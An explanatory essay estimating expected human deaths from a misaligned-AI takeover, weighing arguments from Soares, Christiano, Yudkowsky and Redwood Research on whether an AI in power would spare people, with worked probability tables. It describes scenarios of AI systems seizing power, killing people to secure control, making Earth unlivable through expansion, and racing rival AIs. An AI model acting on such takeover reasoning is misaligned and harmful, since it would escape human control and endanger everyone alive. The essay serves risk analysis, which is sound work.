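# Expected deaths from AI takeover when it is uncertain whether the AI would spare people

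## The claim that a survivable takeover matters little to people alive today

AI safety researchers try to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. One of their main worries is an AI takeover. A company could train a system to pursue certain aims but end up, perhaps without noticing, with one that pursues others. If that system became capable enough to outmanoeuvre governments and armies, it could take power for itself. Researchers disagree about how likely this is and about what would then happen to the eight billion people alive today, though the second question gets much less attention.

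*The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) with anything like today's methods. Others think that an AI that had already taken over would gain almost nothing by killing people and might have a slight reason to spare them. This view can lead to the conclusion that people who would probably survive a takeover can leave AI safety to those who worry about the far future.

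### The argument and where people attack it

In full, the reasoning runs:

1. Misaligned AI may take over the world.
2. If it does, it will probably spare people.
3. People alive today care mainly about their own survival.
4. So AI safety is a low priority for people alive today.

Denying premise 1 does not challenge the conclusion, because anyone who thinks AI will never seize power can conclude that takeover is a low priority without considering how the AI would treat people.

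Premise 2 is the most disputed. MIRI rejects it outright. Its president, Nate Soares, argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem, the problem of giving an AI the aims its makers intend. Theories about what a powerful AI would want, experiments on existing systems, and researchers' published estimates all bear on this premise.

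Another objection is that the conclusion does not follow even if premise 2 is true. A 60 percent chance that the AI spares people and a 99.9 percent chance both count as "probably", but expected deaths would be negligible only if the chance were near the top of that range. Someone who does not know what the AI would want cannot justify a probability that high. According to this objection, that ignorance is enough to imply a great many expected deaths.

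Some people who take AI risk seriously support Premise 3. One commenter on Soares's post wrote that most people care far more about whether they, their loved ones and their society will be killed than about who controls the cosmic endowment (the resources of the reachable universe). Soares replied that many people profess such preferences when asked, but he guessed that on reflection they would realize they were mistaken.

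The conclusion also depends on what AI safety is compared with. For people alive today, the comparison includes the risk of dying of old age while they wait for better medicine. Bostrom (2026) uses this comparison in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to suggest that a very high risk of misaligned AI might be tolerable. Such an argument could make AI safety a low priority even if a takeover would kill many people, so it needs a separate answer.

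### What a takeover is

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which Ryan Greenblatt wrote in 2025 for the AI safety research group Redwood Research, uses "misaligned" only for AI systems that end up going egregiously against their developer's intentions and that no other group of people controls. This definition excludes an obedient AI controlled by a dictator, which is a serious but separate problem.

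A takeover happens when misaligned AI systems seize effectively all the power that Earth's civilization has. Redwood Research excludes two kinds of outcome that people often count as takeovers. In the first, AI systems pay or trade for their power and largely keep their side of the bargains. In the second, digital descendants of humanity, such as human minds running on computers, hold an appreciable share of the power.

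These exclusions affect estimates of how survivable a takeover is. The writer Matthew Barnett complained in a 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* that "disempowerment" is too vague, because it could describe a world in which humans receive less than 1 percent of all income and still enjoy a high standard of living. Someone who counts a gentle, negotiated handover as a takeover will find takeovers survivable, so their estimate is a poor guide to hostile ones.

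A hostile takeover could still unfold in very different ways. Suppose AI systems run most of the world's data centres, factories and military drones, then stop taking orders, and nobody can switch them off. They aren't trying to harm people, but they build as fast as physics allows, covering farmland with factories and releasing waste heat until the oceans boil. Nearly everyone starves or dies from the heat. In Soares's own scenario, the AI encloses the sun to collect its energy, and whatever part of the living world it has not already burned for fuel freezes. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who replied to Soares, thought the wrecked climate was a more plausible and more important cause of death.

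Now suppose a slightly different AI takes over in the same week, and its jumbled aims include a weak preference for leaving people alone. Some soldiers die in the first days, but almost everyone survives. The AI then puts its most polluting industry in space, farms and hospitals keep running, and most people are richer than before. They have permanently lost any say in important decisions.

The two stories differ in the AI's disposition, meaning what it would want to do with people once it had full power. It might care about them greatly, slightly or not at all, or it might want something from them that they would hate. Calling an AI misaligned means only that its aims conflict seriously with what its developers intended. The death toll also depends on how the AI takes power. An AI that cared slightly about people might still kill a large part of humanity on the way to power if that made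 winning more certain, and Redwood Research thinks very small amounts of concern would do little to prevent such deaths.

### What counts as death, and as survival

In the Redwood Research notes, "death" includes more than biological death. An AI also kills a person, in this sense, if it alters them without their informed consent in a way that they would find about as bad as dying, or that turns them into someone extremely different. Rewiring every brain to adore the AI would count as killing everyone. Uploading a person, which means scanning their brain and running it as a program, counts as death only if they didn't consent and wouldn't be fine with it on reflection.

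A person is spared, then, if they are alive when the takeover comes and do not die of it in this wide sense. An AI with very little concern for people might destroy the biosphere but keep them alive in a shelter, and everyone in the shelter would count as spared. A survival rate also does not reflect fates that leave people alive but are as bad as death or worse.

Some disagreements that look factual depend on these definitions. Soares allows that an AI might save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, who could then revive those people. He still calls this death, because their bodies would burn first. Another commenter in the same discussion does not count someone as killed if the AI freezes their brain and revives them later. The two could agree on every physical event and still give very different estimates of how many people die.

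Redwood Research counts a takeover as causing extinction only if every human in the universe is dead within 300 years of the takeover, and because of it. If people make an informed choice to stop existing, or to turn themselves into something very inhuman, that is not extinction. An AI that wiped out humanity and later simulated some humans with no real link to anyone now living would still have caused extinction. Because the window is so long, an AI that let everyone live out their natural lives but permitted no births would also seem to cause extinction, without having killed anyone now alive.

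### Three numbers behind "the chance of doom"

People in the field ask each other for their "P(doom)", or probability of doom. One reader of Soares's post had expected everyone to treat extinction as the overwhelmingly likely result of misaligned AI. After finding that they did not, the reader asked whether "P(doom)" meant the chance of misaligned AI, of everyone dying, or of bad outcomes in general.

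The answers can lie far apart even for one person with consistent beliefs. Take someone who puts the chance of takeover at 20 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, and who accepts the guesses of Redwood Research about what follows: a 25 percent chance of extinction, and about half of living people dead in expectation. (The half is the 25 percent chance that all die, plus roughly 35 percent of people dying in the remaining 75 percent of cases.)

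| What "doom" might mean | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 20% | 20% |
| AI takes over and every human dies | 20% × 25% | 5% |
| Expected share of living people whom the takeover kills | 20% × 50% | 10% |

Even careful writers use the phrase in more than one sense. Bostrom uses it for the chance that AI causes human extinction, but adds in a footnote that it could more generally stand for the expected fraction of people who die when superintelligence arrives. The two are equal only if either everyone dies or no one does.

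The relevant number for the argument about people alive today is the expected share of people killed. If nobody knows in advance who the victims would be, this share equals each person's chance of dying in a takeover. The probability of extinction can badly mislead here. A takeover that killed nine in ten people and let the rest rebuild would add nothing to that probability, but it would still be a catastrophe for nearly everyone alive today. Evidence that humanity would survive as a species therefore supports premise 2 much less than it seems to.

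### People alive now and the case for AI safety

The present-generation view judges options only by how they affect people alive now. It is closely related to what philosophers call the person-affecting view. Bostrom contrasts it with an impersonal perspective, which also counts all future generations that may or may not come to exist. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he described it as a possible component of a more complex and more plausible view.

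The present-generation view also counts more than premise 3 does. It includes the freedom, work and hopes for their children that living people can lose without dying. A reader made a similar point to Bostrom, saying that ordinary people want their kids to have happy lives, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed. A person can therefore give future generations no weight and still regard a takeover that kills no one as a disaster. Survival alone decides the matter only if premise 3 is also true.

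Many people who work on AI risk think the danger to people alive today is reason enough to work on it. According to a summary of the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work*, US government agencies already spend up to $4 million to save one citizen's life, which makes the death of all Americans a $1,300 trillion disaster. Cutting the chance of such a disaster by a tenth of a percentage point would then be worth about $1.3 trillion, even without considering the distant future. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, add a political reason to argue this way. They think a democratic government cannot base its policy on longtermism, the view that the very long run should weigh heavily in what people do now, because it can justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation. They argue that ordinary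 cost-benefit analysis already justifies preventing catastrophes.

The essay *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* argues that AI safety likely needs some concern for future people to be a strong priority, even though the danger may be only ten or twenty years off. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) appeals to the interests of living people to argue for speeding AI up, because he expects it to bring faster medical progress and greater prosperity to billions. His argument resembles the one about a survivable takeover, but it rests on his view that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction in the first place, not on a hostile AI sparing people after it takes over.

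Whether an AI would spare people matters far more to Shulman's kind of case than to a longtermist one. His calculation multiplies the probability of takeover by the number of deaths. If takeovers kill nobody, the product is zero however likely they are, and any remaining case must rest on other harms to the living. A longtermist case loses much less. Redwood Research expects the long-run future to be much worse after a takeover even if humans survive, because they no longer control what happens to the universe's resources. Soares went further, saying that whether humanity ends up in oblivion or in an alien zoo "doesn't much matter" beside securing those resources. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, observes that longtermists seem more focused on AI risks other than extinction than they used to be.

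That difference led to a sharp exchange under Soares's post. The commenter who had defended something like premise 3 told him that if it is false that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, anyone who knows this and says it anyway is using deceptive rhetoric. The commenter added that this could frighten people who care little about the cosmic endowment into worrying more about AI than they otherwise would. Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He said he had not thought about the survival question in great depth because he was mostly focused on making the future of the physical universe wonderful.

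## How uncertainty about the AI's disposition changes expected deaths

Three numbers determine the expected deaths from AI takeover: the number of people alive (N), the probability of a takeover (p), and its lethality (f), the expected fraction of living people who die if it happens.

Expected deaths = N × p × f

The US Census Bureau, in *World Population Day* (2026), projected a world population (N) of 8.2 billion for July 2026. If the probability of takeover (p) is 10 percent, a figure used here only as an example, then N × p is 820 million, and each percentage point of lethality (f) adds 8.2 million expected deaths. Expected deaths are an average over all outcomes, including the 90 percent chance of no takeover. Dividing them by N gives p × f, each person's chance of dying in a takeover.

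AI systems could kill many people in a failed attempt to seize power. Redwood Research includes failed attempts among the ways people might die on the path to a takeover, but N × p × f does not count those deaths if no takeover ever follows.

### Why only the average matters

Lethality is f = 1 − s, where s is the sparing probability. Few people are sure of a single value of s.

Suppose Ada is certain that a takeover would leave each person a 50 percent chance of surviving. Ben thinks the AI would certainly either spare everyone or kill everyone, but he has no idea which, so he gives each possibility 50 percent. Ada's estimate of lethality is 50 percent. Ben's is half of 0 percent plus half of 100 percent, which is also 50 percent. If the probability of takeover, p, is 10 percent, they both expect 410 million deaths. Similarly, someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows only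 that it has either two heads or two tails should both give heads a 50 percent chance on the next toss.

More generally, a person can divide their credence (degree of belief) among several views of what the AI would do. If they give credence c₁ to a view with lethality f₁, c₂ to a view with lethality f₂, and so on, their overall lethality is

f = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …

Expected deaths depend only on this weighted average, not on how far apart the views are or which is most likely. "It will probably spare people" describes the most likely view, so we can infer very little about the average from it.

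Ada and Ben should still react differently to evidence. If an experiment revealed the AI's disposition, Ben's figure would change to either zero or 820 million, while Ada's would stay the same.

### Doubt about a low figure and doubt about a high one

A confident low-lethality estimate might assume that a takeover would almost certainly leave nearly everyone alive, with a lethality of 2 percent. If the probability of takeover, p, is 10 percent, that implies about 16 million expected deaths, which is already not negligible.

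Suppose someone who holds this view is only 80 percent sure of the reasoning behind it. They assign the remaining 20 percent probability to a view on which a takeover kills 80 percent of people.

f = (0.8 × 0.02) + (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.176

Expected deaths rise nearly ninefold, to about 144 million. Each person's chance of dying in a takeover rises from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 57. For comparison, Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* puts the Spanish flu's toll at 50 to 100 million. About 131 million of the 144 million expected deaths come from the view this person thinks is probably wrong.

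Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, described the same effect in scientific assessments of catastrophic risk. They pointed out that a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument's being sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In one example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

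The same amount of doubt changes a high estimate much less. Someone who is confident that a takeover would kill 98 percent of people, but who gives 20 percent credence to a view on which it kills only 20 percent, would still expect it to kill about 82 percent.

f = (0.8 × 0.98) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.824

Expected deaths fall from about 804 million to 676 million, a drop of 16 percent.

If c is the credence in the original view, adding a second view multiplies the original figure by c + (1 − c) × f₂/f₁. When f₁ is tiny, the ratio f₂/f₁ can be very large, and in the first example it is 40. When f₁ is close to 100 percent, the ratio must lie between zero and roughly 1. With 20 percent doubt, c is 0.8, so the second view can multiply a low figure many times over but can reduce a high one by at most a fifth.

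In both examples, lethality changes by 15.6 percentage points and expected deaths by 128 million, rising in the low case and falling in the high one. An increase of 128 million undermines the claim that deaths would be negligible, but a decrease of the same size, from 804 million to 676 million, still leaves a great many deaths.

If the argument for a low estimate of deaths is flawed, the estimate has more room to rise than to fall. Ord and colleagues considered the objection that a flaw could also mean the true value is lower, and answered that when an estimate is extremely low, practically any other value is higher. For example, a lethality estimate of 2 percent could fall by at most 2 percentage points but rise by up to 98.

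The 20 percent credence is arbitrary, but much smaller credences also matter. Each percentage point of credence that moves to the 80 percent view adds 6.4 million expected deaths. The total is 23 million with 1 percent credence in that view, 48 million with 5 percent, and 80 million with 10 percent. The original total of 16 million doubles at about 2.6 percent.

That is a lot of confidence to have in a speculative argument. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1 to 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as top journals do, and they treat retraction rates as a lower bound on serious flaws. Arguments about what a future AI would want have been tested far less than most biomedical papers. If these arguments failed, that would also tend to make high lethality more likely. Redwood Research thinks that everyone would die if an AI had effectively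 all power and nothing motivated it to keep people alive.

A second argument that the AI would spare people can reduce the doubt if it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. If two independent arguments each had a 20 percent chance of failing, both would fail only 4 percent of the time, and expected deaths would fall from 144 million to about 42 million. The two main reasons for expecting an AI to spare people are that it might care about them slightly and that aliens or other distant agents who care about people might reward it for sparing them. These reasons are not independent, because both get weaker if caring about people is rare among powerful minds. Greenblatt agreed in the comments under the Redwood Research notes that the two are correlated.

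### Expected deaths across the range

Doubt makes a very small f hard to defend, but it doesn't determine f. Saying "I have no idea" doesn't commit someone to 50 percent. The table gives expected deaths for sparing probabilities from 10 to 90 percent, with N at 8.2 billion. The last column shows how much expected deaths fall when the probability of takeover drops by one percentage point, for example from 10 to 9 percent.

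| Sparing probability (s) | Lethality (f) | Expected deaths, p = 5% | Expected deaths, p = 10% | Expected deaths, p = 30% | Lives saved by cutting p by one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 369 million | 738 million | 2,214 million | 73.8 million |
| 30% | 70% | 287 million | 574 million | 1,722 million | 57.4 million |
| 50% | 50% | 205 million | 410 million | 1,230 million | 41.0 million |
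| 70% | 30% | 123 million | 246 million | 738 million | 24.6 million |
| 90% | 10% | 41 million | 82 million | 246 million | 8.2 million |

Expected deaths grow ninefold from the bottom row to the top. The takeover probability matters just as much. Someone who puts p at 30 percent and s at 90 percent expects 246 million deaths, as does someone who puts p at 10 percent and s at 70 percent. Cutting p by one percentage point reduces expected deaths by N × 0.01 × f, whatever the starting value of p.

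### When takeover and killing have a common cause

The table treats p and f as unrelated. But both could depend on something that nobody knows yet, such as how hard alignment is. In that case multiplying the average p by the average f gives the wrong answer. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus a further term, the covariance:

E[p × f] = E[p] × E[f] + Cov(p, f)

The covariance is positive if p and f tend to be high in the same circumstances and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low.

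In a simple example, alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, a takeover has a 2 percent chance of happening and would kill 20 percent of people. If it is hard, the chance is 18 percent and the lethality 80 percent. Expected deaths are about 33 million in the easy case and 1,181 million in the hard case, which average to 607 million. Multiplying the average chance of takeover, 10 percent, by the average lethality, 50 percent, gives only 410 million deaths. The difference of 197 million comes from the covariance between the chance of takeover and its lethality. If the lethalities were swapped, so that the likelier takeovers were less lethal, expected deaths would be only 213 million.

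Conditional probability gives the same answer without a correction. In the first version of the example, nine out of ten takeovers happen in the hard case, so the expected share of people killed, given a takeover, is 74 percent. Multiplying that by the 10 percent chance of a takeover and a population of 8.2 billion gives 607 million expected deaths. The simple formula is therefore exact as long as f is the lethality *given a takeover*. The result can be wrong if f is based on how a typical AI would treat people, because the AIs that seize power may not be typical.

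*Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* discusses this selection effect. It argues that current AI systems are nicer than most people, but that a takeover would suggest alignment techniques had failed. The failure would mainly be one of corrigibility, the willingness to accept human correction, and would be only moderate evidence that the AI had worse values in other respects. A commenter replied that the difficulty of alignment affects both the chance of takeover and how bad the AI's values would be. If so, partly successful training would make takeover less likely, and killing less likely if takeover still happened, so the covariance is positive.

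There are also reasons to expect a negative correlation between the chance of takeover and the share of people killed if it happens. Redwood Research thinks less powerful AIs would probably kill a higher fraction of people, because they would find it harder to be sure of winning otherwise. *Less capable misaligned ASIs imply more suffering*, which is more about suffering than death tolls, likewise argues that a weaker superintelligence would fight longer and more crudely before it won. But the chance of egregious misalignment rises with capability, as Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* explains. More capable AIs could therefore be more likely to take over but need less violence to do it.

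Impatience could have a similar effect. An AI that cared mostly about the near future might not delay its industrial expansion by even a month to keep people alive. But it would also have less to gain from a takeover whose benefits took years to arrive, and Redwood Research expects it to be more willing to accept deals from humans.

The sign of the covariance between p and f depends on what someone is most unsure about. If they are most unsure how well alignment training works, p and f probably rise together, so multiplying their averages underestimates deaths. If they are most unsure how capable the first AI to attempt a takeover would be, multiplying the averages could overestimate deaths.

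The same problem affects the table's last column. Trammell (2018), in *Which World Gets Saved*, argued that the worlds in which an effort averts a catastrophe may not be average worlds. The argument was about the value of the long-run future, but it also applies to lives saved now. In the alignment example, the average lethality given a takeover is 74 percent, so a one-point cut in p would seem to save about 61 million lives. But it saves 16 million if the work prevents takeovers only where alignment is easy, and 66 million if it prevents them only where alignment is hard. A commenter on *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* suggested that when developers only just fail to solve alignment, the resulting AIs are more likely to keep some human values. If so, safety work that only just prevents a takeover may save fewer lives than the average lethality implies.

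### Half of humanity, or everyone half the time

A lethality of 50 percent could mean that a takeover reliably kills half of humanity, or that it is equally likely to kill everyone or no one.

John Clark Levin, replying in 2026 to the Redwood Research notes, expects a death toll much closer to all or nothing. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of those that kill anyone kill everybody on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles produces forces that kill around half the passengers. He thinks people would fight back against an AI that was destroying their habitat, and would either stop it early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He gives superintelligence only an 8 percent chance of killing between 1 and 99 percent of people.

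Knowing each person's risk of death doesn't tell us whether to expect some people to die or everyone to live or die together. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three buildings in an earthquake zone, each with a one in three chance of collapsing. The expected number of collapses is one, but depending on how the risks are linked, exactly one building might fall in every earthquake, or all three might fall together a third of the time. In a takeover, everyone's survival would depend on the AI's disposition, which makes it more likely that either everyone dies or no one does. However, a war or pandemic during the AI's rise to power could still kill only some people.

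For someone who cares only about surviving, the two patterns are equivalent, because the chance of dying is 50 percent either way. Anyone with a family may see a difference. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, recall an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a family of four must fly and one of the four available planes is defective. Schelling thought they should all take the same plane, since this leaves each person's risk unchanged but nearly eliminates the chance that some will lose the others. If a takeover gave each member of such a family a separate 50 percent chance of dying, there would be a 7 in 8 chance that some died and others were left to mourn them, compared with no chance if it killed everyone or no one.

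People who want their society or their life's work to outlast them have the opposite preference, because a takeover that kills half of humanity always leaves someone to carry on. The US president and vice president fly separately for a similar reason. Rheinberger and Treich use the term "catastrophe aversion" for preferring the less spread-out of two distributions of deaths with the same expected number. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared a certain loss of 200 lives with a one in a million chance of losing 200 million, and would go beyond ordinary cost-benefit analysis by giving priority to preventing the second.

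Most people in surveys don't seem to share this aversion. Rheinberger and Treich found more evidence against it than for it, and in one set of experiments at least 70 percent of participants preferred a gamble to a fixed number of deaths. But the choices were hypothetical, most involved fewer than 1,000 people, and wording could reverse the result. In a problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 78 percent chose the gamble when the options described deaths, but only 28 percent did when the same options described lives saved.

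*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that rational people are ordinarily averse to risk, and infers that N deaths together are at least N times as bad for society as one. On that view, expected deaths understate how bad an all-or-nothing takeover risk is, though people with the preferences that most of the surveys found would say they overstate it. The usual policy measure, expected lives saved, ignores the spread of possible death tolls. Governments that wanted to give catastrophes extra weight would also have trouble applying the standard definition of a more catastrophic risk to AI. As Stefánsson notes, it ranks two risks by how catastrophic they are only when both have precise probabilities, and nobody has those for AI.

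## Theoretical arguments about whether an AI in power would kill or spare people

Nobody has seen how an AI with full power would treat people, so theorists reason from what such an AI might want and what it would have to give up to leave people alive.

### An AI that does not care at all

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. More energy and matter would let it get more of whatever it wants, so he argues that it would strip the living world for energy as long as that yielded more than it took to collect. People often object that the Sun has vastly more energy than the Earth, but the AI could use both. Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a real rival. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than guarding against that forever.

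The argument about rivals is the weaker of the two. A commenter replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every living person, using an amount of energy that isn't large compared with what the person's own body uses. Guarding everyone would therefore take only a small share of an AI's resources if it had already won, though perhaps not if it was still fighting.

The argument about resources rests on solid physics, mainly the physics of waste heat. Nearly all the energy machines use on Earth ends up as heat, which the planet can lose only by radiating it into space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculated that if energy use grows by about 1 percent a year, an Earth-like planet could become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years, whatever the source of the energy. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) sets the limit at the point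 where the Earth's surface reaches the boiling point of water. A rough calculation that ignores the greenhouse effect puts this at about 24,000 times humanity's present energy use, or between 14 and 15 doublings. If robots built more robots fast enough to double energy use every month, energy use would reach that level in about fifteen months, and people would die of the heat well before then.

An AI might not want to expand that fast. Redwood Research acknowledges that it could dislike change or have no use for growth, but one ambitious AI among several would be enough to cause rapid expansion unless the others stopped it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that developers would keep replacing easygoing AIs with more tenacious ones, which solve harder problems and make more money.

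If an AI has full power, wants to expand and has no reason to keep people alive, the sparing probability is therefore close to zero. But this doesn't establish how likely such an AI is. Soares acknowledged in the comments that his case for expecting everyone to die also depends on the claim that the AI probably won't care about people. If someone thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the AI is completely indifferent to people, Soares's argument limits the sparing probability to about 60 percent but doesn't show that it is close to zero.

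### What it would cost to spare everyone

Christiano replied that Soares should ask how much the AI would gain by killing people. He guessed it would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources.

That figure comes mostly from delay. An AI that built as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow it down by closer to a month than a year. Delay loses resources because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies permanently out of reach, but this happens over billions of years. If the reachable region shrinks by one part in five billion each year, a month's delay loses one part in 60 billion, which is within Christiano's range. He considers the energy in the biosphere negligible by comparison.

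Redwood Research also thinks the delay would probably be under a month. Of the ways of sparing people it considers, preserving the Earth's environment would use the most of the AI's resources, though probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people in shelters would take less, and keeping them only as uploads might take about a trillionth. Greenblatt suggested in the comments that the AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, pause while it moved people in, and then resume expanding.

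If sparing people would take so small a share of an AI's resources, a very slight preference could decide whether they live. Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or even on treating fictional characters well. But a very slight preference for a world without people would be just as decisive, so the small share needed is not by itself a reason to expect survival.

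Christiano expects some concern for people because minds form their preferences messily. Humans are the only highly intelligent species we know of, and they devote more than a millionth of their resources to weaker creatures they have no need to help. Using so few resources this way would barely affect evolutionary fitness, so there is little reason to expect natural selection to have eliminated the tendency. Yudkowsky has replied that human kindness depends on many accidents of our evolution, such as living among relatives and having to trade favours, which AI training doesn't reproduce. Christiano answered that AI training has its own pressures towards kindness, since developers reward systems for behaving well towards people.

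One species is so little evidence that it is hard to be 99 percent sure either way about whether an AI would have such concern. Trade with distant or hypothetical civilisations might also give an uncaring AI a reason to spare people, which makes near-certainty of death even harder to defend.

### Why a low price may not be enough

In his essay about sunlight, Yudkowsky argues against the claim that AIs will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compared asking a superintelligence for that much light with asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who then had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would need some reason to pay. The essay is often read as a reply to Christiano, but the claim it addresses is cruder than his. Christiano agrees that the AI would need a reason to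 spare the Earth, but thinks it might well have one.

A harder objection is that an AI's reason to spare people must outweigh every other use it has for the same resources. Most people, for example, could spare the sugar to feed the nearest anthill but don't. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts to stay alive, at 100 watts each. They think an AI would supply that power only if it cared more about keeping people alive than about anything else it could do with it.

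A commenter on the Redwood Research notes argued that someone who cares slightly about something won't necessarily spend even a little on it. For example, a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents will just buy peaches, rather than spend 1 percent of their fruit budget on apples.

A tiny share of an AI's resources could still be enormous. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion. If each has 100 billion stars, a delay that loses the AI one part in 60 billion of them loses it nearly 7 billion stars, or almost one for every person alive. Losing one part in 60 billion sounds like something even a barely caring AI would accept, but the same loss doesn't sound that way when it is described as a star per person.

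Another commenter described an AI that would slow its expansion to save people. It loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses. It would lose 8.2 billion units by killing everyone and nearly 7 trillion, about 800 times as much, by waiting a month. So it would wait a little under an hour to save everyone, but would let them die if saving them took longer.

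Greenblatt replied that he had in mind a different kind of caring, in which an AI would give up a billionth of its resources to keep people alive even after learning how much it had. Many humans seem to care in this way. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He accepted that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would not spare anyone. The critics see ignoring the size of the stakes as a human quirk that would make a mind worse at getting what it wants, so they think advanced AIs are likely to care only about how matter ends up arranged.

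Slight concern for people would also be more likely to lead an AI to spare them if it valued each additional galaxy less than the last. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training AIs to value resources this way, so that they would choose a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100. With billions of galaxies ahead of it, such an AI might care little about the stars it lost in a month. But the paper also argues that such AIs would often accept a modest payment rather than risk a rebellion. An AI that has taken over is therefore less likely to be one of them.

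### Caring about something other than living people

Even an AI that was willing to spend resources on humans might not use them to keep existing people alive. Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but he expects it to build an optimised imitation. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, he and Yudkowsky compare this to conservation. People who want to preserve nature might still edit out the parasites, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might edit them too. It could also grant everyone's wishes without safeguards, so that humanity died the first time someone wished for its death.

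People would fare worse if the AI valued only something they produce. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* gives the example of chickens. Farmers who wanted eggs and meat replaced the chickens of a thousand years ago with more productive breeds, which they housed as cheaply as possible. An AI that valued people only for their art or discoveries would likewise have no reason to spare the people who are alive today.

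Christiano doesn't think the target is so narrow. If people proposed a way to help a weaker species, and the species told them it was as bad as murder, most people would try something else. The AI would only need to avoid doing things to humans that they would hate about as much as dying, which doesn't require a complete theory of what is good for them.

Soares moved slightly towards Christiano's view in that exchange, becoming more inclined to think that a misaligned AI might keep existing people around and warp them to suit its preferences. But Redwood Research counts badly warped people as dead, so this shift does little to raise the probability that an AI would spare people.

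The difference between caring about humanity and caring about living people matters especially on the present-generation view. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that training on human writing might give AIs about as much concern for us as we would have for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which we probably wouldn't let die out if saving it took few resources and was safe. But its author conceded in the comments that a stingy enough AI could let everyone die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. The sparing probability for people alive today would then be zero, even though humanity would have a future.

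### Killing to win, killing by accident and killing on purpose

Redwood Research divides the ways a takeover could kill huge numbers of people into three:

- An AI kills people to help it take power or keep it.
- Its industrial expansion makes the Earth unlivable.
- It actively wants people dead, or wants to do something to them that amounts to killing them.

The argument that an AI would give up little by sparing people applies mainly to industrial expansion, where sparing them would cause only a short delay. During a struggle for power, sparing them may cause the AI to lose. Suppose an AI would give up at most a billionth of everything it could gain in order to spare humanity. If killing everyone raised its chance of winning by one percentage point, sparing them would reduce its expected gain by 1 percent of that total, which is ten million times its limit. In that case, only an AI that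 put people's survival among its main aims would spare them.

Killing people may not help an AI take over, though. Mass murder early on would provoke a stronger response, and an AI that gained control gradually might no longer need to kill so many people by the end. It might also want to keep human allies for a while. Greenblatt finds some reassurance in the fact that coups usually kill only a small share of a country's people. His critics answer that coup leaders need a population to rule and foreign governments to trade with, while an AI with enough robots would need neither. The more rogue AIs there are in different situations, the more likely it is that at least one would benefit from causing something like a pandemic.

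Redwood Research thinks an AI is unlikely to actively want to kill people, but that it's possible. People feature heavily in AI training, so a system could end up with strong and peculiar preferences about them. If it reflected on those preferences, though, it would probably settle on aims that were less specifically about the people alive now. If an AI did want to kill people, slight goodwill toward them wouldn't help much unless it was stronger than the motive to kill.

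Even with industrial expansion, an AI that cares slightly about people might still not spare them, for several reasons. One is impatience. Redwood Research counts an AI as too impatient if it would lose much more than a millionth of what it values from a month's delay. This standard is very strict, since an AI that discounted the future by 5 percent a year, as a business might, would lose about 0.4 percent from a month's delay, thousands of times more than a millionth.

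An AI that cares slightly about people could also fail to spare them if it is racing other AIs. Suppose two equally powerful AIs each double their industry every month, and one pauses for a month to protect people. Its share of the total falls from a half to a third. Christiano thinks this sort of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares doubts there would be a long fight over resources, because he expects a single AI to pull ahead quickly. The AIs could also agree to slow down together, and Greenblatt is fairly optimistic that they would do this before the oceans boiled. But they could just as easily agree to divide everything among themselves and leave people out.

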